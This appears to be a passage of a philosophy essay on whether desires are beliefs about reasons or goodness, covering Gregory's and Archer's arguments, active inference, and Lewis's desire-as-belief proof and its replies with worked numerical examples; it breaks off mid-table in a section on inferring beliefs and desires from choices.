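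Gregory could answer that they are mistaking how vivid a desire is for how strong it is. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, he notes that he wants to avoid torturing people much more than he wants bacon sandwiches, although he thinks about the sandwiches far more often. The example suggests that how often a desire comes to mind is a poor measure of its strength, but it doesn't explain why the same person buys the latte every morning and never the food. To explain that, he needs a further distinction between desire and motivation.

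### Saying "I don't want to"

People often say that they have a reason to do something but don't want to do it. In *Desire as Belief*, a blog post about his book, Gregory (2022) discusses Sarah, who admits that there are good reasons for her to give to charity but says she doesn't want to. He suggests that she means she wants not to give. She would then have two desires, one for each of her beliefs: that she has a reason to give and that she has a reason to keep the money.

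English does allow this reading. "I don't want to get wet" usually means that the speaker wants to stay dry. Gregory's example of Tabatha is also persuasive. She needs dental treatment and insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist, but a minute later she may ring the surgery and say that she wants to see the dentist today. Nobody would accuse her of changing her mind, because what she doesn't want is the pain.

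The reading is less obviously right for Sarah. We could find out more by removing her reasons against giving. Suppose a bank offers to send £50 of its own money to the charity if she taps a button. If she taps it, she did have some desire to help. If she shrugs and puts her phone away, but still says she has a reason to tap, she seems to have the belief without the desire.

Gregory separates desire from motivation to deal with weakness of will and depression. He thinks a desire has the power to motivate but may not do so, just as beer has the power to make people drunk but doesn't if it stays in the bottle. Sally knows that she should stop smoking but carries on. She would say yes if asked whether she would prefer to stop, so she wants to stop but can't motivate herself. On this account, Nora still wants to visit her father during her depression.

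This reply protects Gregory's view from Smith's argument about depression, but it weakens the case for thinking that moral judgements are besires in the stronger sense. The desire-like part of the state is now a power to motivate that can go unused, so someone can make the judgement without being motivated at all. Gregory also restricts his claim to beliefs about one's own reasons. He leaves open whether an amoralist could judge that she morally ought to keep a promise and yet believe she has no reason to keep it. If she could, her moral judgement would not be a desire.

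The opposite problem is that people seem to want to do things they see little or no reason to do. Gregory's example is Amy, a heroin addict who thinks she has very little reason to take the drug but craves it intensely. He offers three explanations. Her weak desire may produce more motivation than it should, a primitive drive that isn't a desire may be pushing her, or both may be happening along with a genuine desire to avoid withdrawal.

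Gregory treats hunger similarly, separating the feeling in the stomach from the desire to eat. People want dessert when they aren't hungry, and someone on a religious fast may be hungry and have no desire for food. The feeling isn't a belief, but we normally take it as a reason to eat, and on his view, believing we have this reason is wanting to eat. He can say that whether the thirsty patient on a drip wants to drink depends on whether she still sees a reason to, even if only to relieve the feeling.

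Animals are a harder case for Gregory, because a cat seems to want milk but probably has no beliefs about reasons. In the earlier paper he suggests that we might credit the cat with a minimal idea of a reason, or say that it has drives rather than desires. In the book he says that many animals have states that only approximate the role of our beliefs about reasons, because our desires respond to reasoning about means and ends far more than theirs do.

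Each of these distinctions is reasonable, but together they may make the view too easy to defend. When someone has the belief and isn't moved, Gregory can say that the desire is failing to motivate, and when someone is moved without the belief, he can say that the cause is a drive. He needs some independent way to tell a desire that is failing to motivate from the absence of a desire.

### Archer's psychopath and Archer's temptation

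Archer addresses this point in *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?* with the example of Sam, a psychopath who enjoys torturing small animals. Sam takes a metaethics course to meet a university requirement, and its arguments persuade him that everyone has a reason not to do what is morally prohibited. He becomes completely sure that he has a reason to stop torturing animals. Archer thinks that anyone who is completely sure of something believes it, so Sam believes he has a reason to stop. But the course hasn't given him any empathy, and he has no desire to stop.

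Someone might object that psychopaths don't have real moral beliefs. Archer answers that the example doesn't depend on moral beliefs. Sam could become convinced that he has a reason to avoid whatever other people disapprove of, and he knows that they disapprove of torturing animals.

Archer also argues that Gregory's other replies don't apply to Sam's case. When Tabatha says she doesn't want to go to the dentist, everyone knows what she means because they know what dentists are like. We have no similar background knowledge that would let us read Sam's words differently. Gregory could say that Sam has a desire that fails to motivate him, but Sam's lack of motivation is no evidence that he has such a desire. Most people have no motivation to eat live cockroaches, and the obvious explanation is that they don't want to.

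Gregory need not accept that Sam lacks the desire just because Archer describes him that way. We can test whether Sam has it by adapting Gregory's treatment of another case. T. M. Scanlon keeps looking eagerly at computer advertisements although he thinks he has no reason to buy a new computer. Gregory says that Scanlon must see some reason to buy one, because he would surely upgrade if it were free and no trouble. We could give Sam a similar choice, between torturing an animal and a harmless pastime that he enjoys exactly as much. Even a weak desire to spare the animal should lead him to choose the pastime. If he is still indifferent, and nothing else is interfering with his choice, Gregory would have to say that Sam has a desire that never makes any difference, and it is hard to see what that adds to Sam's belief.

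Archer's second objection concerns temptation. He imagines someone who believes he has no reason at all to sabotage a colleague's project, because he is convinced that moral prohibitions cancel any reasons on the other side. This person is briefly tempted to do it anyway, and is horrified. If his temptation is a desire, and desires are beliefs about reasons, then he contradicts himself by believing both that he has a reason to sabotage the project and that he has none. But Archer thinks that merely being tempted isn't irrational, provided that the person doesn't give in.

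The same problem arises for the guise of the good if desires are beliefs that things are good, since a person can be tempted by something he thinks has no good in it. It doesn't usually arise for someone trying to give up cigarettes, because he can consistently think he has a reason to smoke and a reason not to.

Gregory accepts that people sometimes have inconsistent beliefs. An ascetic may believe that pleasure never gives anyone much reason to do anything, and still want a particular pleasure, such as a warm bath. That is plausible when one belief is general and the other is specific. The *Mind* reviewer offers a harder case, in which someone who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of creamy red paint that reminds them of a strawberry smoothie, and feels strongly inclined to drink it. They know that it is paint, that it would taste awful and that they have no reason to drink it,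 so it would be very odd if they also believed that they had a weighty reason to. Gregory can say that the inclination isn't a desire, but most people would call it one, and it isn't just a bodily feeling either, since it is directed at the paint's look and apparent taste.

### Desires as appearances

The paint drinker's experience is a little like seeing a straight stick look bent in water. This suggests the quasi-perceptual view, on which to desire something is for it to appear good. Stampe's comparison of desires to perceptions is an early version of this view. Appearances can conflict with beliefs without any irrationality, so the view easily accounts for Archer's temptations.

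*Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* contains three objections to the view that desires are appearances. The first is that desires respond to information and reasoning, whereas no amount of reasoning changes what colour a wall looks. The second is that desires can be irrational, and appearances can't. Suppose you would rather go to a conference by train than by plane, rather go by plane than stay at home, and rather stay at home than go by train. Your preferences are irrational. But if line A looked longer than line B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, you would be experiencing an illusion without being irrational. Gregory's third objection is that appearances don't make actions rational. If you have measured the Müller-Lyer lines and know that they are equal, the way they look gives you no reason to bet that one is longer.

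McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, replies to the first objection. When you want coffee, it appears good to you in light of what you believe and imagine about it, such as its taste and the lift it will give you. If you then remember that you just brushed your teeth, you imagine the taste of coffee mixed with mint, and the coffee no longer appeals. The new information changes your desire by changing what you were responding to.

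McCormack gives a comparable example from perception. Giulia walks through a forest where the young eucalypts have round leaves and the old ones have long, trailing leaves, and she sees them as two kinds of tree. Her friend Valentina explains that the leaves of this species change shape as the trees age. Giulia now sees the round-leaved trees as young versions of the others. Perception can therefore respond to what someone learns, even though it isn't a belief.

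This account also explains why desires are often slow to change in response to evidence. You may judge that a third coffee would make you feel sick and still want it, because you are used to imagining coffee as delicious. McCormack thinks we expect this of desires but not of beliefs. If you show someone good evidence that the museum is closed, you expect her to stop believing that it is open, but not to stop wanting to go in. A defender of Gregory could object that the comparison is unfair, since evidence that the museum is closed isn't evidence about whether it is worth visiting. The coffee is a better example, because the evidence in that case concerns whether drinking it would be worthwhile.

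Testimony is harder for McCormack to explain. Gregory saw a trailer that made *The King's Speech* look excruciatingly dull, but the reviews and his friends said it was excellent, and he wanted to see it. If his friends had praised the acting, he could have imagined the film differently. But suppose they only said, "Trust me, it's great." He would have learned almost nothing new about what the film was like, and he might still have wanted to go. Gregory's view explains this easily, because he would have come to believe that he had a reason to go.

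Grzankowski (2021), in *A Puzzle for Evaluation Theories of Desire*, argues that inner conflict is misdescribed both by the view that desires are appearances of goodness and by the view that they are beliefs. His example is someone who has been seeing a manipulative person and judges that there is no good at all in meeting them again, but still waits by the phone, longing for a message. Grzankowski, unlike Archer, thinks there is something irrational about this. If the desire were only an appearance of goodness, it would be no more irrational than seeing a straight stick as bent in water. If it were a belief, the person would be contradicting himself like someone who says that grass is green and that it isn't, and people who can't get over a bad relationship are not that confused.

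Grzankowski's solution is that attitudes can be fitting or unfitting. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, belief is fitting if it is true, and desire is fitting if its object is good. The person with the phone must have at least one unfitting attitude, because the judgement is unfitting if meeting again would be good, and the desire is unfitting if it wouldn't. This explains the conflict without making the desire a belief. A Humean could accept it too, if she agrees that some things are better objects of desire than others.

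Allan Hazlett's book *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* (2024) develops the related idea that desires can be accurate. According to Gregory's (2026) review of the same title, Hazlett holds that a desire is accurate only if its object is good. Nihilism, the view that nothing is good, then poses a problem for him. If it were true, all our desires would seem to be irrational, yet it might still be all right to want some things. Accuracy makes desires like beliefs in one respect, but it doesn't follow that desires are beliefs, since a map can be accurate too.

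*Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023) argues more broadly against desires that both represent and motivate. The paper extends Archer's temptation cases to disagreements between people. If my desire for another drink represents the drink as something I have reason to have, it conflicts with your belief that I shouldn't have one. Such conflicts are very common, and the paper argues that they are easier to understand if desires don't represent anything. It supports this by listing ways desires differ from beliefs. Desires can be much more vivid, they persist in the face of evidence and lead to wishful thinking, complex ones resemble hunger and thirst, and people can want to do things they see no reason to do. For example, someone with a spare minute may scroll through news he has already read just because he wants to.

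The differences are real, but the appeal to disagreement adds little, because people's beliefs also conflict all the time and nobody concludes that beliefs don't represent anything. The scrolling example is a bigger problem for Gregory, though he can say that passing the time is a weak reason.

The same paper describes something very like a besire in a fire brigade. When the alarm rings, the brigade learns that there is a fire and becomes motivated to put it out. The paper argues that if fire brigades had mental states of their own, the best explanation would be a single state that both informs and motivates, and since such states probably don't exist, corporations don't have mental states. But suppose the crew are on strike when the alarm rings, so they know where the fire is but stay in the station. They then have the information without the motivation, which is what we would expect if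 the brigade normally combined a belief about the fire with a standing aim of putting fires out.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats desires as beliefs of a different sort. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the mismatch between the predictions and the actual input. It can do this by changing its predictions, as in perception, or by acting to make them come true.

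Suppose you are about to raise your arm from your side. Your motor system predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes reduce the error by moving the arm. This looks like one state with both directions of fit towards a single content. It also faces the problem of Ben's window, since the brain should drop the prediction when it senses that the arm is still down. In these models, the brain avoids this by briefly giving less weight to sensations of where the arm is now. But the prediction isn't a belief in the ordinary sense, because you wouldn't assert that your arm is already up or reason from it.

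Andy Clark, in *Beyond Desire?* (2020), argues that predictions can play the role we usually give to desires. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press also discuss theories that merge the two, but they think these theories leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained.

Whether desire really disappears is easier to judge from the mathematics of choice. For each course of action, the agent calculates a number called expected free energy, and it favours the action with the lowest. One way to write it is:

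G(π) = D_KL[ Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C) ] + E_Q(s | π)[ H(P(o | s)) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- π is a course of action, o is an outcome the agent might observe, and s is a state of the world that it can't observe directly.
- Q(o | π) is how probable the agent thinks each outcome is if it takes that course of action, and Q(s | π) is the same for each state.
- P(o | C) is the distribution of outcomes that the agent prefers, with C standing for its preferences. It is written as a prediction, so a strongly preferred outcome has a high probability.
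- D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. It is zero if they are the same.
- P(o | s) is how probable each outcome is in a given state, and H, the entropy, measures how uncertain the outcome is in that state. E is the average over the states the agent expects.

The first term is the risk that the agent won't get the outcomes it prefers. The second is ambiguity, which is high if the agent expects to end up in states where it can't tell what it will observe.

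A walker is choosing between two cafés. She will know which one she is in, so each café counts as one state. The first has hot soup with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. If she wants soup, her preferred distribution might be 0.9 for soup and 0.1 for no soup. For the second café, the risk is then 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74, and the ambiguity is 1. The table also includes the case where she doesn't care about soup and her preferred distribution is 0.5 for each outcome.

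| Preference | Café | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants soup | First | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Wants soup | Second | 0.74 | 1 | 1.74 |
| Doesn't care | First | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Doesn't care | Second | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If she wants soup, she goes to the first café, but if she doesn't care, she has no reason to prefer either café. Her estimates of what each café serves are the same in both cases, and only P(o | C) differs. Her estimates could also change while her preferences stayed the same, for example if she heard that the second café had hired a better cook. The belief-like and desire-like parts of the model are therefore separable, as beliefs and desires are on the Humean theory.

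Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer defend a similar conclusion in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022). They distinguish models of movement, which need not contain desires, from models of decisions, which contain terms that correspond to what an agent desires and how strongly. They illustrate this with simulations of an agent that leaves a dark room. If the brain worked only to avoid surprises, staying in the dark might seem best, since very little happens there. The agent's reasons for leaving depend on how they set it up, and they use the model to distinguish seeking information from seeking reward.

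Being a probability distribution doesn't make P(o | C) a belief, because a probability can represent things other than how likely the agent thinks something is. If the walker learns that no café in town has soup today, she will expect to go without, and Q(o | π) will change. In the standard model, P(o | C) stays at 0.9 for soup, as we would expect of a desire she now knows she can't satisfy. Some versions let an agent come to prefer whatever it often observes, so after enough days without soup, P(o | C) would fall too. Her preferences would then adapt to her circumstances, as human desires sometimes do, but the model would still store them separately from her expectations about lunch.

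## Lewis's proof against desire-as-belief

The walker's wish for soup and her expectations about the cafés were separate quantities, perhaps only because the model was written that way. David Lewis had a more general argument for treating desire and belief as separate. In "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996), he considered the view that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she is confident that it would be good. He tried to prove that nobody who learns from evidence in the standard way could keep her desires and beliefs matched like this.

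The proof worried others besides defenders of besires. Graham Oddie thinks that an ideal person's desires would be in harmony with her beliefs about what is good. If Lewis is right, she can't have this harmony and be fully rational. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that people who think goodness depends on our desires have the same problem. They may want to say that a rational person desires something to the degree that she expects it to satisfy her, and Lewis's proof would apply to that too.

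### Jeffrey's decision theory

Lewis worked within the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey uses two functions to describe a rational person. For each proposition, her credence function, C, gives a number for how confident she is that it is true, and her desirability function, V, gives a number for how welcome its truth would be.

A proposition can usually come true in several ways. Its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those ways, weighted by how likely each one is if the proposition is true:

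V(A) = C(S₁ given A) × V(A and S₁) + C(S₂ given A) × V(A and S₂) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one is true. C(S₁ given A) is the person's credence that S₁ and A are both true, divided by her credence in A.

Suppose the council in Mina's village is deciding whether to build a bypass. If the road took lorries out of the village, she would put its desirability at 10. If it only brought more cars to the area, she would put it at −4. She thinks that if the council builds it, the first outcome has a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6. The desirability of the bypass is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−4), or 1.6.

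The theory also needs a rule for learning, called conditionalisation. When Mina learns that E is true and nothing else, her new credence in any proposition is her old credence in it given E. She rules out every possibility in which E is false and scales up her credences in the others until they add up to 1. None of this requires her to value anything in particular, so a Humean can accept all of it.

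### The proof

For each proposition A, Lewis introduces a second proposition, Å, pronounced "A halo". We can read it as "it would be good if A were true". The desire-as-belief thesis is that for every A and every rational person:

V(A) = C(Å)

This requires V to be measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis can choose such a scale as long as V has upper and lower limits, because more than one pair of functions fits the same preferences.

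His 1988 proof covers uncertain evidence and involves a good deal of algebra, and he later called it "needlessly complicated". The 1996 proof is short:

1. Suppose V(A) = C(Å), and that this remains true after any rational change of belief.
2. If someone learns A, her new credence in Å is C(Å given A). By the thesis, this is also the new desirability of A.
3. Learning A does not change the desirability of A.
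4. So C(Å given A) = C(Å).
5. But some evidence makes these two credences unequal, even if they were equal before.
6. So the thesis does not remain true after every rational change of belief.

The third step is known as Invariance. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, shows why it seems to follow from Jeffrey's theory. The weights in the average for V(A) are already credences given A, so learning A doesn't change them. If the value of each complete outcome also stays fixed, V(A) can't change.

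For the fifth step, let A be the proposition that the council builds the bypass. Mina's credence in A is 0.5 and her credence in Å is 0.4. She thinks the two are independent, so her credences in the four combinations are as follows.

| | The bypass would be good | It wouldn't be good |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds it | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The council doesn't build it | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A reliable councillor who knows how the vote will go tells Mina, "If we don't build it, we'll have missed out on something good." Mina takes this to rule out the possibility that the council doesn't build the bypass and it wouldn't have been good, so she learns "A or Å". The remaining credences add up to 0.7, so her credence that the bypass would be good rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. But her credence that it would be good given that the council builds it is still 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so the two are no longer equal.

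Other remarks would have had other effects. The table treats each one as ruling out a single combination from the original four.

| What Mina learns | C(Å) | C(Å given A) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "If we don't build it, we'll have missed out on something good" | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| "If we build it, it will be good" | 0.57 | 1 |
| "It won't be both built and good" | 0.25 | 0 |

Weakening the thesis so that desire is only roughly equal to belief, or proportional to it, doesn't help, because evidence can drive the two credences far apart in either direction. The middle two rows show this, and Hájek and Pettit (2004) make the same point about Lewis's proof in *Desire Beyond Belief*.

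The thesis holds in trivial cases, for example if Mina is already certain whether the bypass would be good. But it holds only for people who have no doubts or no preferences, as the title of Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi's *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) indicates. A theory of desire with that restriction isn't much use.

### Desire as a conditional belief

Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if Mina gets something good and 0 if she doesn't. Jeffrey's averaging rule then gives V(A) = C(Å given A), whereas the desire-as-belief thesis gives V(A) = C(Å). Huw Price proposed in 1989 that anti-Humeans should use the conditional credence instead. Lewis's proof doesn't work against this version, because C(Å given A) is already conditional on A and so doesn't change when A is learned.

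Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis argued that Price's equation amounts to another view, which he called Desire by Necessity:

V(A) = C(G given A)

On one view, G is the proposition that something objectively good happens, and it is the same for everyone. Lewis had no proof against this view. But it implies that two rational people who started with the same credences and saw the same evidence would want the same things. Lewis had meant to refute the more modest view that a person's beliefs determine what she wants, but that equally well-informed people may still want different things.

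Campbell thinks the original thesis survives too. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that it would be good if H were true, and trivially false that it would be good if H were false. The thesis therefore gives H a desirability of 1 and its negation 0. The averaging rule and Invariance then imply that V(A) = C(H given A), and so C(Å) = C(H given A). Campbell concludes that Å is a conditional proposition, and that Lewis begged the question by drawing A and Å as overlapping regions that can grow and shrink separately.

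But no proposition with a fixed content could behave as Campbell's Å does. The councillor's first remark can't change C(H given A), because it rules out no possibility in which A is true. Yet outside the trivial cases it raises C(Å), whatever proposition Å is. Lewis had proved a similar result about conditionals in 1976. Campbell recognises that Lewis could appeal to it, but says this would be a different argument and that the result is disputed. One way to dispute it is to deny that conditionals express propositions. But if "the bypass would be good" doesn't express a proposition either, Mina can't have an ordinary belief in it, and the thesis was supposed to identify her desire with such a belief.

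### Does learning that something is true change how much you want it?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. Jeffrey understood V as news value, meaning how much a person would welcome the news that a proposition is true. Consider a tautology, such as "either the test is clear or it isn't". Since this is never news, Jeffrey gave it a constant desirability, conventionally 0. Averaging over the two possible results then gives:

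C(clear) × V(clear) + C(not clear) × V(not clear) = 0

Suppose Ella is waiting for a test result, and a clear result would be 100 units better than the alternative. If her credence that it is clear is 0.5, the desirability of a clear result is 50 and that of the alternative is −50. If her credence is 0.99, they are 1 and −99, because good news would hardly surprise her and bad news would be a shock. Once she is certain that the result is clear, its desirability is 0. This fits Socrates' remark in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't already have.

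Philosophers haven't always noticed the conflict. Stefánsson writes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Jeffrey himself relied on Invariance or something close to it.

Lewis defended Invariance in a way that doesn't depend on how we set the scale. He thought that a complete possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, so we can value it by that hypothesis without consulting our own opinions. For example, he highly valued the possibility that pain is the only good and everyone is about to be in everlasting agony, because pain is good in that possibility, although he gave it almost no credence.

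Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a possibility would have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone can accept that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without accepting that any propositions evaluate themselves. This is a fair objection to the defence, but rejecting Invariance doesn't rescue the original thesis. If the desirability of a clear result falls to the neutral point when Ella learns of it, then by V(A) = C(Å), her credence that a clear result is good must move to the neutral point too. Learning that she is healthy would therefore make her less sure that it is good to be healthy.

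They accept that beliefs about goodness vary in this way. They think the variation comes from the choice of zero point and doesn't change the ranking of possible worlds from better to worse. That is reasonable if the belief is about how good something is on an adjustable scale, but less so for a credence that something is good, since credences aren't on an adjustable scale in the same sense.

### Separating facts from values

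Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the thesis and Invariance can both hold if we restrict their scope. They treat each possible world as a pair, one part covering the non-evaluative facts and the other covering what is good. A person's credence in a world is her credence in the first part multiplied by her credence in the second. The thesis applies only to purely factual propositions, such as that the council builds the bypass, and Å is purely evaluative. A and Å are then independent, and remain so as long as the person learns only non-evaluative facts.

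This doesn't cover the councillor's remark, which rules out a combination of a fact and a value. Bradley and List say we shouldn't expect Invariance to hold anyway once facts and values are correlated. In their example, we are athletes judged on a decathlon. If we are good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres, we may prefer a world in which the scoring favours high-jumpers. If we then learn that we will do well in the 100 metres after all, we may prefer one that favours sprinters.

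Such correlations are common. If Mina trusts the council's judgement, its decision to build would be evidence that the bypass is good. Giving up Invariance doesn't save the thesis in these cases. If good outcomes are worth 1 and others 0, the averaging rule alone gives the bypass a desirability of 0.4 after the councillor's first remark, although C(Å) is 0.57. Rescaling V after each piece of news wouldn't guarantee that the new figure would be 0.57.

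### Letting "good" mean different things

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but note that it assumes Å is the same proposition for everyone and stays the same when beliefs change. (Campbell reads Lewis differently, as allowing Å to vary from person to person.) If "it would be good" can express a different proposition each time Mina's beliefs change, after the councillor's remark it might express one to which she gives credence 0.4, and the thesis would still be true.

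Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. Mina can always find some proposition with the right credence. If she is sure that a raffle with tickets numbered 1 to 100 is fair, her credence that the winning number will be 40 or lower is 0.4, but nobody would say that this belief is her desire for a bypass.

The reply is interesting only if there is an independent reason to think the meaning changes. Hájek and Pettit find such reasons in several existing theories. On the view G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who says the bypass is good expresses the belief that she approves of it, so the content depends on who is speaking. James Dreier holds that she is saying the bypass meets certain standards, which may be her own. Some consequentialists say the right act is the one that would do the most good on average, by the agent's own credences. On their view, when new evidence changes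 a doctor's credences about two drugs, it also changes what it takes for a prescription to be right.

One difficulty with subjectivism is that if Mina says the bypass is good and her neighbour says it isn't, each is describing their own attitude, so they don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit reply that people usually assume their minds work alike, so a difference in attitude suggests that at least one of them has gone wrong and gives them something to argue about.

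Even if this is right, it doesn't supply a besire. Mina's belief that she approves of the bypass is a belief about one of her desires, and people can be mistaken about what they approve of. Hájek and Pettit themselves suggest that their proposal may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's view. Hume wanted to keep desires separate from beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on desires, but whether someone approves of something does depend on her desires.

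### How good something is and how likely it is to be good

Bradley and Stefánsson also give an argument against the simple thesis that doesn't involve learning. You are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. Your credence that it would be good if Ann were saved is perhaps 0.95, and likewise for Bob. You also think that saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. On the simple thesis, the desirability of saving Ann is 0.95, so your credence that it would be good to save both would have to be about 1.9, which is impossible because no credence can be higher than 1.

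"Twice as desirable" here means that, if it is certainly bad for both to drown, you would be indifferent between saving Ann for sure and a gamble with an equal chance of saving both or neither. A defender of the thesis could say that you should be less confident that it would be good to save Ann. But with six friends in the water, your confidence that it would be good to save any given one could then be at most one in six. The defender could instead say that saving both is only slightly better than saving one. But then, once one friend is back in the boat, you should hardly care about saving the other.

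The example shows that the simple thesis does not distinguish how sure someone is that a thing is good from how good she takes it to be. Lewis knew that he had simplified, and in 1988 he extended his proof to a version with degrees of goodness, but the extended proof also relies on Invariance.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offers a thesis that keeps the two apart. A rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness:

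V(A) = the sum, over every degree i, of i × C(Gᵢ given A)

Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Suppose the world is good to degree 0 if Ann and Bob both drown, 1 if one survives and 2 if both do. If Bob has a 0.1 chance of surviving, the desirability of Ann's being saved is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.1. The desirability of both being saved is 2, nearly twice as much, but you can still be certain that saving Ann would be good.

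Broome's thesis agrees with decision theory because it is Jeffrey's averaging rule applied to degrees of goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson notice that learning that Ann is safe changes the news value of her being safe but doesn't change C(Gᵢ given A). They resolve this conflict by letting the content of each Gᵢ change as the person learns, much as Hájek and Pettit do with "good". If V measures how good the world would be on a fixed scale, rather than news value, there is no conflict and the contents need not change.

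Broome says that Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept his thesis, because their disagreement is about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Humeans think they do.

### Causal decision theory

Jeffrey's V(A) reflects everything that A would be evidence for, including things A wouldn't cause. If the council builds roads only when the local economy is healthy, news that it is building one is welcome partly because it indicates that the economy is healthy. Causal decision theorists think that someone choosing what to do should ignore this kind of evidence. They instead use U(A), which measures how good things would be if that person brought A about.

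Lewis was a causal decision theorist about choice but thought V was the right measure of desirability. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, argue that anti-Humeans may escape the proof by adopting a version of causal decision theory. To see why this is attractive, suppose Mina were the one deciding, and whether the bypass would be good didn't depend on whether she built it. After the councillor's first remark, U(A) would be 0.57 × 1 + 0.43 × 0, or 0.57, which equals C(Å).

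Williams replies that the contradiction comes back. On one common formulation, U and V are the same for someone who is certain how the outcomes depend on what she does, so Lewis's proof applies to her. A similar argument works if we define U in terms of objective chances and the person knows the chances.

Williams's argument requires someone who knows how things depend on her act but is still unsure whether the act would be good. Mina couldn't be this person if the only question was whether the bypass would take lorries out of the village, because once she knew the answer, she would know whether the bypass would be good. But a patient might be, if he knew that an operation had a 0.4 chance of doing him good. He would then also have to learn the equivalent of "A or Å" about a chance event that hasn't happened yet. That is possible in principle, but less ordinary than learning what the councillor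 told Mina.

The contradiction doesn't come back on one formulation, which defines U using the person's credences about what would happen if she acted and reads Å as a statement of the same form, "if A were true, things would be good". Williams rejects this formulation because following it can lead to terrible choices. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets to play a game in which he tosses a coin a great many times, and you go to hell if it always lands heads. If you refuse, you get one sweet. On some theories of "would", including Lewis's, it is true that the coin wouldn't land heads every time. You would then give hell no weight and play for the extra sweet.

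Defenders of the causal escape could look for a better theory of "would", although Williams expects similar problems with any theory that doesn't follow the chances. They would still have to answer the example of Ann and Bob, which Bradley and Stefánsson also apply to the simple causal thesis.

Williams's preferred response is to doubt that a rational person could learn every proposition in the way the proof requires. Perhaps Mina can't learn a fact about the road without changing any of her views about what is good. But the proof needs only some cases in which the credences differ, and it is hard to see why believing the councillor would be irrational.

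### What follows for besires

Lewis's equation connects a desire with a belief, rather than describing a single state that is both. But in the 1996 paper, he says that instead of a necessary connection between the two, we could speak of "states that occupy a double role, being at once beliefs and desires". He takes these descriptions to be equivalent.

The besire thesis is close enough to desire-as-belief for Lewis's proof to refute it too. Suppose that Mina had a besire whose single strength was both her credence that the bypass would be good, C(Å), and her desire for it, V(A). The two values would then always be equal. But after the councillor's first remark, the besire would need a strength of 0.57 as a belief and 0.4 as a desire, which is impossible for a state with only one strength.

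A necessary connection between desires and beliefs wouldn't show that besires exist, because two distinct states can be necessarily connected. Ruth Weintraub pointed out that no proof is needed to refute the desire-as-belief equation as a claim about ordinary people, whose desires are too confused to satisfy it. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore read it as a demand of rationality. This makes it a poor test of Humeanism, since Humeans such as Smith can accept that rationality requires some desires to accompany some beliefs.

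For the same reason, the proof shows at most that a person with a besire of this kind would sometimes fail to be perfectly rational, not that nobody has besires. Byrne and Hájek suggest that anti-Humeans could say the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised agents. It wouldn't be strange for Mina to want the bypass more after hearing that the village might miss out on something good, even though this would be a mistake by Jeffrey's standards.

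Some besires also don't fit the equation. In Park's example, two people are equally confident that bribery is wrong, but their besires motivate them to different degrees. Gregory likewise ties the strength of a desire to how weighty the person believes a reason to be, not to how sure she is that there is one. Neither view relies on the equation, so its failure doesn't refute them.

The equations that survive don't describe besires either. In Desire by Necessity and Broome's thesis, the strength of a desire depends on conditional credences, which are relations between a person's beliefs rather than beliefs in any one proposition. Williams notes that on Broome's version, the judgements that motivate are about complete outcomes, whereas we might also want the belief that it is good to give this money to charity to motivate someone. After hearing the councillor say either "If we don't build it,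 we'll have missed out on something good" or "If we build it, it will be good", Mina has a credence of 0.57 that the bypass would be good, but her desire for it should be 0.4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Her belief that it would be good can therefore stay the same while her desire changes, although all her beliefs together may still determine how much she wants it.

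## Why choices alone do not separate belief from desire

Lewis's proof takes Mina's credences and desirabilities as given. To find out what they are, an observer would have to work largely from her choices, and each choice depends on both. If a man crosses the road to avoid a dog, he may think it will probably bite and be mildly bothered by the prospect, or think it probably won't but be terrified of being bitten. Watching him with other dogs could tell us more, but even a complete record of a perfectly consistent person's preferences can fit more than one pair of beliefs and desires. This is a problem for the separability test, because an observer who can't tell which part of a state is belief-like can't tell whether that part has changed.

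### Two descriptions of Mina

Suppose the council will do exactly one of three things: build the bypass, leave the roads alone or widen the road through the village. Here are two descriptions of Mina's attitudes.

| | Credence, first description | Desirability, first description | Credence, second description | Desirability, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
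| No change | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wider road | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |

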